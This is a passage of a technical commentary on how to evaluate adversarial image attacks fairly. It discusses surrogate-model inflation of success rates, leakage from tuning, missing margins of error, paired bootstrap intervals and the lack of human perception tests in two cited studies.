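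3. Use visibility measures of different kinds, and have people judge a sample of the matched images.
4. Give every attack the same amount of computation and the same number of tuning trials, and tune on images that don't appear in the final results.
5. Report the uncertainty of the difference between attacks.

Dai and colleagues do the first two steps well. They sweep budgets over a sixteenfold range, and the success rates they match near 50% differ by less than a percentage point.

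However, counting the surrogate in the average success rate inflates the rate most for weak attacks. If PGD fools the surrogate on nearly every photo, its 32% average over eight models implies an average of only about 22% on the seven unseen ones. OPS would drop only from 96.1% to 95.5%. Matching attacks by average success rate still works if they fool the surrogate equally often, so this flaw probably doesn't invalidate the reply to Zhao and colleagues.

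Tuning the strength of ST's penalty for each attack on the evaluation photos gives ST an advantage over the plain attacks, but does not affect how the plain attacks compare with one another. Choosing the strength on 500 of the photos and reporting results on the other 500 would remove this advantage.

Dai and colleagues' main table gives no margins of error. Adding ST raised PGD's success rate by 0.33 percentage points, or about 26 of the 8,000 combinations of photo and model. Differences this small may not recur on other photos, so the finding that ST raises the success rate of six of the seven attacks is weaker than it sounds. The improvement in LPIPS is more convincing because it appears for all seven attacks and averages 17%.

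Repeating the runs measures only part of the uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues ran their attacks five times on 1,000 photos. Sixteen attacks gave identical results each time, and the success rates of the other seven had standard deviations of at most 1.3 percentage points. But even an attack with no randomness could score differently on another 1,000 photos. If the true success rate is 50%, the choice of photos gives the rate measured on one model a standard error of 1.6 points. A paired bootstrap accounts for this variation by drawing 1,000 photos at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and computing the difference between the two attacks on those photos. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is an approximate confidence interval.

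Dai and colleagues used nine visibility measures but no human viewers, and acknowledge that such measures don't fully match human perception. Zhao and colleagues had ten graduate students make 3,000 comparisons between pairs of attacked images. The students rated images from trained generators, such as GAP's, lowest in quality. But all the attacks had the same budget, so the students weren't comparing attacks at equal success rates. The missing experiment would show viewers MI-FGSM's images at 22 levels and MDCSMEF's at 6, where both attacks succeed about half the time, along with unaltered photos to measure false alarms.
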